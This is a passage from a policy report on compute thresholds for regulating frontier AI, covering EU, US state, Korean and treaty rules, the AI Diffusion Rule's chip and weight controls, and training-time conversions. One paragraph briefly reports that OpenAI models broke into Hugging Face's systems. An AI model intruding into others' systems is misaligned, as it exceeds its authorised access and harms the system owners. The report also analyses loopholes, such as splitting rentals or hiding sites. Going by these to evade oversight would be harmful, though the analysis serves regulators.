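A higher threshold would let officials concentrate on fewer developers and match the American and Korean laws. It would also exempt some companies from testing models that may be quite dangerous, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same compute. The French and German argument about burdens on local firms has little bearing on that risk.

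California and New York both combine a compute threshold with a test of company size. California's SB 53 was the first state law to require standardized safety disclosures from frontier developers, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Its heaviest duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

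New York's RAISE Act originally used compute to decide which developers were large. Before the law took effect, the legislature replaced that test with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes. It also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The 10^26 definition of a frontier model remains. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and New York's Department of Financial Services can issue further rules.

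The revenue test exempts small firms, but revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is. A startup with billions of dollars from investors and few customers could train one of the world's largest models and still avoid the main duties until its revenue reached the threshold.

**South Korea.** The Korean threshold of 10^26 operations is in a decree under the AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The safety duties apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and poses a risk of serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer could therefore exceed the threshold and still dispute whether the duties apply.

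### How far a universal threshold reaches

These laws apply regardless of a developer's nationality, but each covers only part of the world. The EU's law applies to models offered on the EU market, and a foreign company that offers one there must also appoint a representative in the EU. The law does not apply to a Chinese company that serves only customers in China, however large its training run.

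The EU has strong enforcement powers over companies that want European customers. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). These powers are of little use against a foreign military laboratory, because it has nothing to sell in Europe.

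It's less clear whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI later reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that such models are outside the Act. If they were, a company could avoid the Act's duties for its most capable model by not releasing it.

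The state laws apply to developers and models with a connection to the state. New York's covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" there, according to AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*. AI Law Wiki suggests that California's may apply more broadly outside the state. Since most leading American developers are based in California or do business there, a state law can affect much of the US industry. South Korea's act also covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market.

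A treaty would bind its members and could cover training by their governments and armies, which market rules don't reach well. But it wouldn't bind countries that stayed out, so some treaty proposals add something like a country tier. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements and finds export controls on AI chips in three of them. One would also restrict non-members' access to cloud computing. The training-compute threshold in such a treaty would apply equally to all members, while the chip rules would treat non-members differently.

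### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Four of the eight proposals give numerical thresholds: *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* by Scher and colleagues (2025), *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues (2025), and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025). For each, Koopmanschap and Barten separate the threshold for forbidding an activity from the threshold for requiring a license or monitoring.

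| Proposal | Forbidden above | Licensed or monitored above |
|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement* | 10^24 operations; 10^23 for post-training | Monitoring: 10^22 operations or 16 H100 chips |
| *Toward a Global Regime* | 10^25 operations | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 operations; speed of 10^19 per second | License: 10^25 operations or 10^17 per second; also for changes that increase a model's capabilities |
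| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations; speed of 10^20 per second | License: 10^25 operations or 10^18 per second |

A developer whose training run reaches 10^25 operations has to notify the European Commission. The same run would need a license under *A Narrow Path* or *Keep the Future Human*, and anything larger would be illegal under *Toward a Global Regime*. By Belfield's estimate, GPT-4 took 2 × 10^25 operations to train, which is over the limit in the two lowest bans. Those bans would therefore forbid new training runs on a scale that companies reached in 2023.

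In each of the three proposals with both kinds of limit, oversight of training runs begins at one hundredth of the compute at which they are banned, so inspectors have a chance to notice a run before it becomes illegal. In *An International Agreement*, the hardware limit also gives them time, since 16 H100s at full speed would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations.

A ban with a low compute threshold covers more dangerous models but is harder to enforce, because a violator needs fewer chips. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can usually find a data center with about 10,000 H100s, which draws some 10 megawatts and has distinctive cooling equipment. One with 1,000 H100s looks much like a hospital or an office building from above, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. At the 50 percent utilization that the Commission assumes in its examples, 1,000 H100s would reach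 10^24 operations in a little over three weeks but would need more than 60 years to reach 10^27.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out actively concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, and a site with 100,000 could reach 10^27 operations in about eight months. The 10,000-chip figure is based on a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

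Inspectors don't have to search for data centers if they know where all the chips are. Public information doesn't currently show this. Epoch AI, which tracks AI computing, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but had located only about 15 percent in specific data centers. A low universal threshold therefore needs a chip registry or some other control over hardware. Without such controls, the threshold would mainly bind those who declare their chips.

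### The case for a first filter and its critics

Compute thresholds spare most developers from regulation. Belfield argues that the companies capable of frontier training runs do them only once or twice a year, so compliance costs a small fraction of what they spend on a model. Before such rules existed, governments often learned of a new model when its developer announced it publicly. A threshold gives governments notice while they can still ask for tests or better security.

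The Commission uses training compute for a similar practical reason. It considers compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability, but it could not write a complete list of the tasks that make a model general-purpose. A small company can estimate training compute by multiplying parameters by tokens far more easily than it can test its model on every such task.

The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) objects that thresholds based on a single measure depart from the technological neutrality of the rest of the AI Act. The Act's rules for AI systems depend on what people use a system for, whereas the compute threshold depends on how a developer built the model. Two models with the same abilities can fall on opposite sides of the threshold because one developer trained more efficiently.

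Critics have also found ways to build a capable model with little compute that counts toward a threshold. *Beyond Training* lists fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding a trained model, and letting a model compute for longer when it answers. The EU's instructions address some of this by counting merged weights and a developer's own fine-tuning, but they don't cover the extra compute a model uses when it answers.

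These objections rule out treating 10^25 or 10^26 as the point where danger begins. They are weaker against using the threshold to decide which developers must run tests, provided that officials can also examine models below it. The Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk whatever its training compute.

Verification is a harder problem, since regulators have only the developers' own figures. Ansari describes how a regulator could check those figures against the chip-hours, networking and power use that cloud companies already record for billing. But each company sees only its own part of a training run split across several providers, and the records don't cover developers that own their data centers. Software can recognize AI training from such data with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model, but researchers haven't systematically tested it against developers who disguise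 their work.

The most direct method would be a meter on the chip. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for arithmetic operations, but engineers designed them to find faults, and someone with access to the chip's firmware could probably manipulate them. Ansari cites an estimate that tamper-resistant hardware mechanisms would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to become widespread.

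Self-reporting may be good enough for domestic rules that require developers to notify regulators and test their models. A developer that lies avoids only some paperwork and testing, and it risks fines and a damaging leak from its own staff. Under a treaty that bans large training runs, a government could gain a military advantage by cheating and might protect the developer that helped it. Rival states would need much better evidence than a reported number, and secure meters for training compute are unlikely to be common before the early 2030s.

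## The AI Diffusion Rule: both layers in one regulation

Some of the treaty proposals would combine a limit on training compute with export controls on chips. The US government came closest to writing such a combination into law with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It published the rule on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule would have required exporters to get a license to send advanced chips to any country, and to send abroad the weights of the largest closed models (those whose developers do not publish the weights). According to the law firm Steptoe (2025), the rule would have imposed the first export controls on model weights.

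### The chip layer

The worldwide license requirement covered chips in the top performance category, such as Nvidia's H100. Officials could not sensibly review every sale, so the rule included several exceptions, most of which depended on where the buyer was based.

The law firm Perkins Coie sorts countries under the rule into three tiers. The top tier was the US and 18 allies: ten EU members (Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden), Norway, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The Bureau said it chose places whose governments try to prevent diversion and whose companies would use AI in ways that serve interests shared with the US. The bottom tier was Macau and the arms-embargoed countries of group D:5, where the rule changed nothing and the presumption of denial remained. All other countries, about 120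 according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025), were in the middle tier and faced caps.

The rule gives its quantities only in total processing performance. An H100 has the same TPP as an H200, about 15,800, which gives these equivalents:

| Provision | TPP | H100s (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Small-order shipment that the exporter must announce to the Bureau | 3.2 million | 200 |
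| Small orders without a license, per company per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Allied company's purchases above which the Bureau must see its certificate | 253 million | 16,000 |
| National allocation for a middle-tier country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Highest national allocation after government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |

A company needed no license for chips it received in an allied country if it and its ultimate parent were both based in allied countries. It only had to sign a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to anyone based or located outside the top tier, and not to rent them to such customers for training a model above the rule's compute threshold. A Swiss company with a data center in Germany would still have needed a license, because Switzerland was in the middle tier.

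Any company outside the bottom tier could receive about 1,700 H100s a year without a license if it bought them directly from the exporter, not through a distributor. Subsidiaries of the same parent shared one limit. The Bureau considered this quantity far too small to train the most advanced models, and it wanted universities and ordinary businesses, which don't plan to train such models, to be able to buy chips without delay.

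Small orders do not seem to have counted toward the national allocation, because the Bureau planned to add up only the chips it had licensed. Thirty unrelated companies in one country could therefore have imported about 51,000 H100s in a single year, slightly more than the country's allocation for all three years. The Bureau would at least have learned of this from the exporters' notices.

**The national allocation.** A company in a middle-tier country that wanted more chips had to apply for a license. Officials would presume approval until the country had received about 50,000 H100s over the three years, and after that they would follow a policy of denial. The default limit was the same for every country, whether India or Iceland. Most of the 120 countries would probably never have come near it, so it mattered mainly to the few with plans for very large data centers.

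Chips that failed or were resold stopped counting toward a country's allocation, and chips exported before 2025 never counted. Applicants had to attach a purchase order, and a license generally lasted one year instead of the usual four, which would have made it harder to reserve part of an allocation and leave it unused. In *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security also promised a public dashboard showing how much of its allocation each country had used. A government could get its allocation raised by up to 100 percent by assuring the US that it would protect the chips, but no country was listed as having done so when the rule came out.

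Data center operators that the Bureau had validated in advance received chips outside a country's allocation, so the allocation was not a firm ceiling on the computing power there. The rule is unclear on whether the allocation applied to an allied company that wanted to build in a middle-tier country without being validated. One paragraph gives any company based in an allied country a presumption of approval, while the next applies the allocation to all shipments into a middle-tier country.

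The Bureau wanted companies in the middle tier to be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier". The allocation probably would not have limited them to such models, since a single cluster of 50,000 H100s could perform more than 10^26 operations in less than two months.

### The model layer

The rule added entry 4E091 to the US control list, covering the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more. Fine-tuning and other later training counted toward that total, but collecting and curating the data did not. The entry would therefore have covered a closed model that an American developer had trained with 3 × 10^26 operations and wanted to keep copies of abroad.

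The developer's nationality made no difference at this step. The entry also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to US export law, which in practice meant most large models. If a French company had trained a model of this size on Nvidia chips in France, it would have needed US permission to send the weights to a customer in India.

The next step depended on the nationality of whoever would receive the weights. The developer could store them without a license in an allied company's data center in Germany, or in its own data center in Malaysia, if the site met certain security conditions. It needed a license to give them to a Malaysian company, and officials would presume denial, as they would for a Chinese company. The rule therefore had three tiers for chips but only two for weights. A Malaysian company could expect permission to buy thousands of H100s, but the written rule gave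 it no better chance than a Chinese company of receiving a controlled model.

The rule used the universal threshold to determine which models it controlled and the list of allies to determine who could have them. A developer could still train a model of any size in the United States without a license, a report or a safety test, as long as the weights stayed in the country. US export law often treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, but the rule exempted permanent employees of American and allied companies, so a Chinese engineer at an American laboratory could have kept working with the weights.

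The rule did restrict some training abroad. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), a plain-text copy of the regulation, includes a condition that bars validated operators from training a controlled model outside the allied countries without the Bureau's permission. If the American company that planned a run of 2 × 10^26 operations in Malaysia had built its data center there as a validated operator, it would have needed that permission, but it could have done the same run in Texas without it. The restriction depended on where the chips were, not on the risks of the finished model.

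The weight control also partly covered a Chinese company renting chips inside the US, a case the November 2026 rule seems to leave open. The rental still wouldn't have been an export, but the company would have needed a license to send the finished weights to China. The Bureau told American cloud providers that helping to train a controlled model for any company based outside the allied countries was a warning sign, and that they should ask whether the customer meant to export the model. The control would have worked only above 10^26 operations, and only if the customer wanted to keep its model private.

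### Open weights and the moving threshold

The rule did not control published weights, however much compute was used to train them. The Bureau of Industry and Security knew of no open model above 10^26 operations at the time and judged the best open models to be less powerful than the best closed ones. It also thought that the benefits of open weights, such as those to small companies and AI safety researchers, outweighed the risks for now. A company could train an open model further and keep the result private, and the result stayed exempt if the extra training took no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the operations needed to match the best open model, whichever was higher.

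Open models could also raise the threshold for closed ones. A closed model was exempt if its training had taken fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best open model on widely used benchmarks. If someone published an open model that would take 4 × 10^26 operations to match, the threshold would rise to that figure, and the American developer's model, at 3 × 10^26, would no longer be controlled. Developers could make this judgment themselves, using government guidance, or ask the Bureau to make it. Either way, the result would have depended on which developer's training methods were assumed, since developers differ in efficiency.

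This arrangement makes sense if the aim is denial. A rival has no reason to steal a model when it can download a better one for free, so restricting the weaker one would lose American companies sales without denying the rival anything. It makes much less sense as a way to reduce risk, since a dangerous model does not become safer when somebody publishes another that is just as dangerous. The threshold would have risen as publicly available models became more capable, and a Chinese company could have raised it by publishing a good enough model.

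### Storing weights abroad

The security conditions on storage were detailed. Companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet them, a year after publication.

A data center that held controlled weights had to meet the high level of FedRAMP, the US government's security standard for cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. The site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. The operator could not let anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country enter unescorted, and it had to run a program to detect insiders who might steal or misuse what they had access to.

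Other conditions addressed the risk that someone would copy the weights out over a network. The operator had to store the weights on machines that no other organization used and limit how fast data could leave through every connection. If a connection was fast enough for someone to extract the full weights within six months, the operator could offer access only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface, such as one that lets customers send questions and receive answers. For a one-terabyte model, this would have applied to any connection faster than about 63 kilobytes per second, which is slower than an ordinary home internet line.

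All of these protect against theft, so a developer could meet every one without testing whether its model would help someone make a weapon.

### The officials' reasons

Earlier controls rested on the view that even a few advanced chips could help the Chinese military, while the Diffusion Rule focused on large quantities. The Bureau wanted the clusters that train frontier models to be in countries with little risk of diversion or misuse. It cited public reports that Chinese companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries where exporters needed no license. With a worldwide license requirement, officials could review any large sale.

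The Bureau also had reasons not to be too strict. It thought American companies might have to build large clusters abroad to stay ahead, and that foreign companies would find valuable uses for AI that American ones would miss.

The main argument for controlling model weights was that a single theft could be enough to lose control of a model. Whoever has a copy can send it anywhere in the world at once, and can remove the model's safeguards more easily than someone who only uses it through a chatbot. A terrorist group that obtained one copy might have the model's abilities permanently. The Bureau called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures if they appeared. It chose a threshold of 10^26 operations partly because smaller models were already on servers all over the world, so controlling them would have achieved little. Government experts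 also expected the next generation of models, trained with about 10^26 operations, to make it much easier to do things that threaten national security.

These are mostly arguments for denial, but the Bureau also gave one about safety more generally. It said that spreading the most advanced weights and the largest clusters in stages would leave time to understand the risks of each generation and develop protections first. The preamble also quotes a memorandum by President Biden warning that AI could do harm "even without malicious intent". Both points are reasonable, but the rule gave nobody the job of studying those risks during the delay. Executive Order 14110 did require developers to report their safety tests, but President Trump revoked it within a week of the rule's publication. After that, the rule could still slow the spread of large models to other countries, but the companies building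 them had no corresponding duty.

### Protests and defenses

Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, responded at once with *NVIDIA Statement on the Biden Administration's Misguided 'AI Diffusion' Rule*. He argued that the rule would weaken American competitiveness without reducing any threat, and that it would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. The second objection was weak. Some gaming chips were powerful enough to fall under the worldwide license requirement, but the rule extended an existing exception so that chips not designed or marketed for data centers could go to any country outside the bottom tier without a license.

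The company had a large financial stake in the rule. It earns more from chips sold abroad than from those sold in the US, and it had lobbied against the rule with Microsoft and Oracle, as Fortune (2025) reported, citing other outlets. Its argument about competitiveness could still be right. A country that had used up its allocation would have had a strong reason to look for another supplier, and a policy of denial would have prevented American companies from responding.

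In a statement quoted in CRN Asia's *NVIDIA believes AI Diffusion ruling is misguided*, Nvidia also complained that the government had drafted the rule in secret. *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, instead attributes the rule to a broad process across government agencies and to concerns that Trump's officials would share. The two accounts are compatible. The Bureau said it had worked for a year with the Departments of Defense, Energy and State and the intelligence agencies, but it asked for public comments only when it issued the finished rule.

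The rule put many countries friendly to the US in the middle tier, including Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel (Fortune, 2025). It also split the European Union, with ten members in the top tier and 17 outside it. Chips would not have moved freely within the EU's single market, because a German company that bought them without a license had to promise not to pass them on to a Polish one. Poland, a NATO ally of the US, had the same default allocation as any other middle-tier country. According to Morrison Foerster, both industry and US partners and allies protested.

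Before Nvidia protested, the White House had argued, in a statement quoted by CRN Asia, that the rule encouraged the spread of American technology while constraining countries of concern. Fox Business' *Nvidia pushes back on Biden admin's 'misguided' AI order* includes another defense, that any such policy had to weigh adversaries' capabilities against allies' wish to share in the benefits. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued that allocations fixed for three years would make the market more predictable.

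The Bureau also pointed out that the rule put no new restrictions on using AI through applications or online interfaces, so a business in a middle-tier country such as Poland could have used the best American models without holding their weights. This would have satisfied most users, but not a government that wanted a domestic AI industry or worried about relying on a foreign company's servers.

The case for a worldwide license requirement seems stronger than the case for the allocations. A license requirement would have let officials stop a suspicious sale in any country, which is useful when smugglers can move between countries. A uniform allocation would have restricted honest buyers with large plans as much as dishonest ones, in countries the US had no reason to treat as rivals.

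### The end of the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. According to Steptoe, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations.

The announcement did not change the regulations. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted afterward that the Bureau had told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule but had not yet repealed it or given a date for a replacement. This situation lasted 18 months. Some parts of the rule had written the Bureau's older guidance into law, and Morrison Foerster pointed out that it was unclear whether those parts were still valid.

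The Bureau of Industry and Security formally withdrew the worldwide license requirement in its remote-access rule of November 19, 2026. The same rule deleted entry 4E091, and with it the 10^26 threshold for exporting weights. Gibson Dunn's prediction was half right, because the new rule uses a list of five countries, instead of about 120 allocations, to address the old concern about chips reaching China through other countries, but it does not replace the control on weights.

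One of the two parts of the Diffusion Rule that survived is an exception for manufacturing. It lets private companies outside the bottom tier receive controlled chips without a license in order to develop, produce or store such chips and the computers that contain them. The products must be for customers outside the bottom tier, and the company must not use the chips to train AI. Without this exception, a factory that assembles servers in Malaysia could need a license for the chips it puts into them.

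The other part of the Diffusion Rule that the Bureau kept expanded US jurisdiction over foreign-made chips. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export law can apply to a chip made entirely abroad if the manufacturer used certain American technology, software or equipment. For advanced chips, this had depended on the destination country, but the Diffusion Rule extended it to all destinations. A chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Japan can therefore be subject to US export law even though the Japanese buyer needs no license for it.

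## Converting chip limits into training limits

The Diffusion Rule set its chip allocations in total processing performance (TPP), a measure of computing speed, and its threshold for model weights in the total number of operations used in training. Converting one into the other requires an assumption about how long the chips will run, just as converting speed into distance requires a travel time.

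### The formula and the speed of an H100

The hardware method of estimating training compute links the two layers:

training FLOP = number of chips × FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their top speed that chips reach in practice. It is below 100 percent because chips spend some of their time waiting for data. The conversions below assume 40 percent utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. At the 50 percent used in the European Commission's examples, each training run would take a fifth less time.

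The speed of an H100 is easy to get wrong. Nvidia lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second for the SXM, the fastest version of the chip, but that figure assumes sparsity, a technique that lets the chip skip some multiplications by zero. In a data sheet for the H100, Nvidia (2024) notes that the speeds are half as high without it. Developers generally train large models without sparsity, so the useful speed is about 989 trillion operations per second:

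989 × 16 bits ≈ 15,800 TPP

Using the advertised speed would give twice the correct TPP and half the correct training time. The H100 NVL is slower than the SXM version, with a TPP of about 13,400, so a limit of 12,000,000 TPP allows about 760 SXM chips or 900 NVL chips.

Converting a TPP limit into a training time doesn't require a chip count. Dividing the limit by 16 gives the speed in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. For the November 2026 rule on remote access, 12,000,000 TPP becomes 7.5 × 10^17 operations per second. At 40 percent utilization, the chips perform 3 × 10^17 operations each second, and a run of 10^26 takes:

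10^26 ÷ (3 × 10^17) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds ≈ 10.6 years

The table applies the same method to two limits from the Diffusion Rule and to the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Only the November threshold is in force.

| Limit | Operations per second | H100s | Time to 10^25 | Time to 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 rule, remote access: 12 million TPP | 7.5 × 10^17 | 760 | 1.1 years | 10.6 years |
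| Diffusion Rule, one company's small orders in a year: 26.9 million TPP | 1.7 × 10^18 | 1,700 | 172 days | 4.7 years |
| Diffusion Rule, national allocation: 790 million TPP | 4.9 × 10^19 | 50,000 | 6 days | 59 days |
| Executive Order 14110, cluster | 10^20 | 101,000 | 3 days | 29 days |

### What the numbers suggest about their purpose

The November threshold is much lower than it would need to be just to keep Chinese companies from renting enough chips for a frontier training run. In 90 days, 760 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a ninth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. The Bureau of Industry and Security says in the preamble that it is concerned with computing power for "training or running" advanced models, and running them takes far fewer chips.

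At two operations per parameter, a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs 2 × 10^11 operations to produce a token. Utilization is often low when a model is answering, because the chips have to keep fetching its weights from memory. By a rough calculation, 760 H100s could produce about 375,000 tokens per second even at 10 percent utilization, enough for 7,500 copies of the model to write 50 tokens per second each. That would be a considerable resource for cyber-espionage, which the Bureau lists among its concerns. The 12,000,000 TPP limit is therefore easier to understand as a limit on large-scale use than as a limit on training.

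The strictest treaty proposals would still not let this much computing power go unsupervised. At the November threshold, a renter could reach 10^24 operations, the level above which *An International Agreement* would forbid training, in 39 days. The same 760 chips are more than enough for training that some researchers consider too dangerous to permit, even though they are too few for a rival to keep up with the frontier.

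Such a site is also small and fairly cheap. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a 2026 blog post, puts the price of an H100 at $40,000, so 760 of them would cost about $30 million. At about one kilowatt per chip, the ratio that Koopmanschap and Barten use, the site would draw less than a megawatt, too little for satellites to detect it reliably. The Bureau will have to rely on exporters and data center operators to find out who the customers are.

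The Diffusion Rule's small orders were too small for training the most advanced models, as the Bureau intended. A company with one year's worth of chips would have needed almost five years to reach 10^26 FLOP, but less than six months to pass the EU's threshold of 10^25.

The national allocation would have kept a middle-tier country's training runs below 10^26 operations only if its companies didn't combine their chips. One operator with all 50,000 H100s would have needed 59 days to reach that total, but if ten companies had received 5,000 each, any one of them would have needed 1.6 years. Officials would have had to look for such combinations when they reviewed applications.

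Under Executive Order 14110, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold for clusters could have completed a reportable training run in 29 days. A cluster a third as large could have completed the same run in about three months. Its owner would not have had to report the cluster, although the developer would still have had to report the run. The cluster threshold therefore covered only sites that could complete a very large run quickly.

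Two of the treaty proposals set the same limit of 10^27 total operations but different speed limits. Under *Keep the Future Human*, a cluster running at the speed limit of 10^20 operations per second would reach the limit on operations in about 290 days, so each limit could matter in practice. *A Narrow Path* sets the speed limit at 10^19 operations per second, and a cluster at that speed would need nearly eight years to perform 10^27 operations. Few developers would wait that long, so the speed limit would be the main constraint under that proposal.

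### Where the conversion breaks down

These chip limits can make a large training run too slow to be attractive, but they can't cap the number of operations because they don't restrict how long the owner may run the chips. Over three years, the national allocation of 50,000 H100s could have completed 18 separate runs of 10^26 operations. A ten-year run is possible in theory, but better chips would make it pointless long before it finished.

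Counting chip-hours would distinguish a company that rents 10,000 chips for a weekend from one that keeps them for a year, which a TPP limit can't do. Ansari describes a proposal by Egan and Heim under which cloud companies would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at certain fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. A customer could avoid the warnings by dividing its work among several cloud companies. At 40 percent utilization, 10^26 operations take about 70 million H100-hours, and 10^25 take 7 million. A customer that rented 760 H100s continuously would use about 6.7 million H100-hours in a year.

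**Precision.** Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers doubles an H100's speed but leaves its TPP unchanged, so the same permitted chips could reach a training-compute threshold in half the time. A developer that could do all its training in 8 bits would reach 10^25 operations at the November threshold in 193 days instead of more than a year. With a full national allocation, it would reach 10^26 in 29 days instead of 59. The real gain is smaller because developers usually keep some calculations at higher precision.

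Counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones has a different effect on a limit in operations per second, such as the one in Executive Order 14110. The training time stays at 29 days, but half as many chips reach the limit. An owner of 60,000 H100s would be below the limit of 10^20 when counting 16-bit operations and above it when counting 8-bit ones.

**Customers.** A cloud company may divide one cluster among many customers, none of which can train a large model with its share. The November threshold covers only the part of a data center that serves companies from arms-embargoed countries or Macau, but it's unclear whether the Bureau adds those customers' computing power together. Morrison Foerster refers to computing power for "companies", Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to "an entity", and the Bureau's preamble uses both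 wordings. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 80 H100s at one site and the Bureau adds them up, the operator needs a license, even though each company would need about ten years to reach even 10^25 operations. If the Bureau counts each customer separately, the operator doesn't need a license, but a single company could rent under ten names to stay below the threshold.

**Other uses.** The formula assumes that every chip works on the same training run, but owners also use chips to run experiments and serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. A country's or company's chip count therefore gives an upper limit on its training compute, and the actual amount may be far lower.

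TPP is an even worse guide to how much work finished models can do. Epoch AI found that capacity for running AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing speed supported nearly 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. A fixed TPP limit meant to restrict the use of models would therefore loosen every year, even without new chip purchases.

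### The largest data centers

The number of operations per second needed for a cluster to count as very large has risen quickly. xAI says its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis started with about 100,000 H100s, whose combined speed is almost exactly the threshold in Executive Order 14110. Epoch AI reported in June 2026 that the record for a single data center had doubled every seven months since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024.

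If that trend continued until December 2026, the record has doubled four times, and the largest site has the computing power of about 1.6 million H100s. It could complete a run of 10^26 operations in less than two days if it did nothing else. The true figure could be quite different, but a cluster threshold of 10^20 operations per second would have covered one or two exceptional sites in 2024 and would now cover many ordinary ones.

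Limits on a country's stock of chips become outdated in the same way. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips, which Epoch AI counts as equal to 2 million H100s. Those shipments would have filled 40 of the national allocations that the Diffusion Rule set for three years. If the government had kept the allocations unchanged, they would have become much stricter relative to the frontier, and a training threshold of 10^26 would have covered more and more models.

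### Training across several sites

A developer that can't get enough chips in one place may try to train a model at several sites at once. In the simplest method, each site trains a full copy of the model on different data. After each step, the sites combine their changes to the weights so the copies stay identical.

The difficulty is the amount of data the chips have to exchange. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, has 800 gigabytes of weights. H100s in the same server can exchange data at 900 gigabytes per second, so sending that amount takes about a second. Over a connection of 100 gigabits per second, the networking speed in Executive Order 14110, it takes 64 seconds. If the arithmetic for each training step took ten seconds, chips on the slower connection would spend most of their time waiting for data.

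Developers can avoid much of the waiting by letting each site train alone for many steps before the sites combine their results. If the sites in this example combined results only once every 100 steps, they would train for 1,000 seconds and then wait for 64, losing about 6 percent of their time. But the sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same number of operations.

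This matters for any threshold that applies to one site, such as the cluster threshold in Executive Order 14110. Two data centers with 60,000 H100s each would both have been below that threshold of 10^20 operations per second, but together they could have performed 10^26 operations in 24 days if the distance between them didn't slow them down. If it reduced their speed by a fifth, the run would have taken about a month, roughly as long as on a single cluster at the threshold.

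The November threshold leaves a similar loophole if a Chinese company rents from several unlinked operators. If it rented 750 H100s from each of four operators and lost no speed, it would reach 10^25 operations in a little over three months. To reach 10^26 in the same time, it would need 40 such operators, which would be far harder to arrange and keep secret.

How such sites train may affect whether the Bureau would treat them as linked data centers. Morrison Foerster notes that the links can be purely digital, so sites that exchange model weights every second seem to qualify. It is less clear whether the sites of four unrelated operators would qualify if their only connection is a customer who copies a file between them every hour. The operators might not know about one another, and the license requirement depends on what the parties know.

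Public evidence suggests that few developers can yet do this at large scale across scattered sites. According to an Astral Codex Ten post, the largest successful decentralized run was only about 0.1 percent the size of a frontier run, and even that used advanced AI chips. The post gives no source for the figure and does not define the frontier. If a frontier run takes 10^27 operations, the decentralized one took about 10^24, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Ordinary devices look even less promising. The post cites an estimate from Plan A, a proposed agreement between the US and China to regulate AI, that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers.

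A company that owns several large data centers and the fast connections between them can split training across sites much more easily. Google wrote in its 2023 technical report on Gemini that it had trained the largest version across multiple data centers. The 0.1 percent figure is therefore reassuring about volunteers and loosely connected renters, but not about large companies or governments.

Training across several sites is also harder to detect. Ansari reports that software for recognizing AI training becomes less accurate when a developer spreads the work across cloud companies. A threshold on total training operations would still apply to the whole run, but regulators would have to combine records from every site to check the developer's reported total.

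## The 2024 cloud rule: identifying customers and reporting large training runs

Cloud companies have many of the records that regulators would need to check a developer's reported compute. On January 29, 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any that trained a large AI model. The proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict the accounts of particular foreign customers or of everyone in a country.

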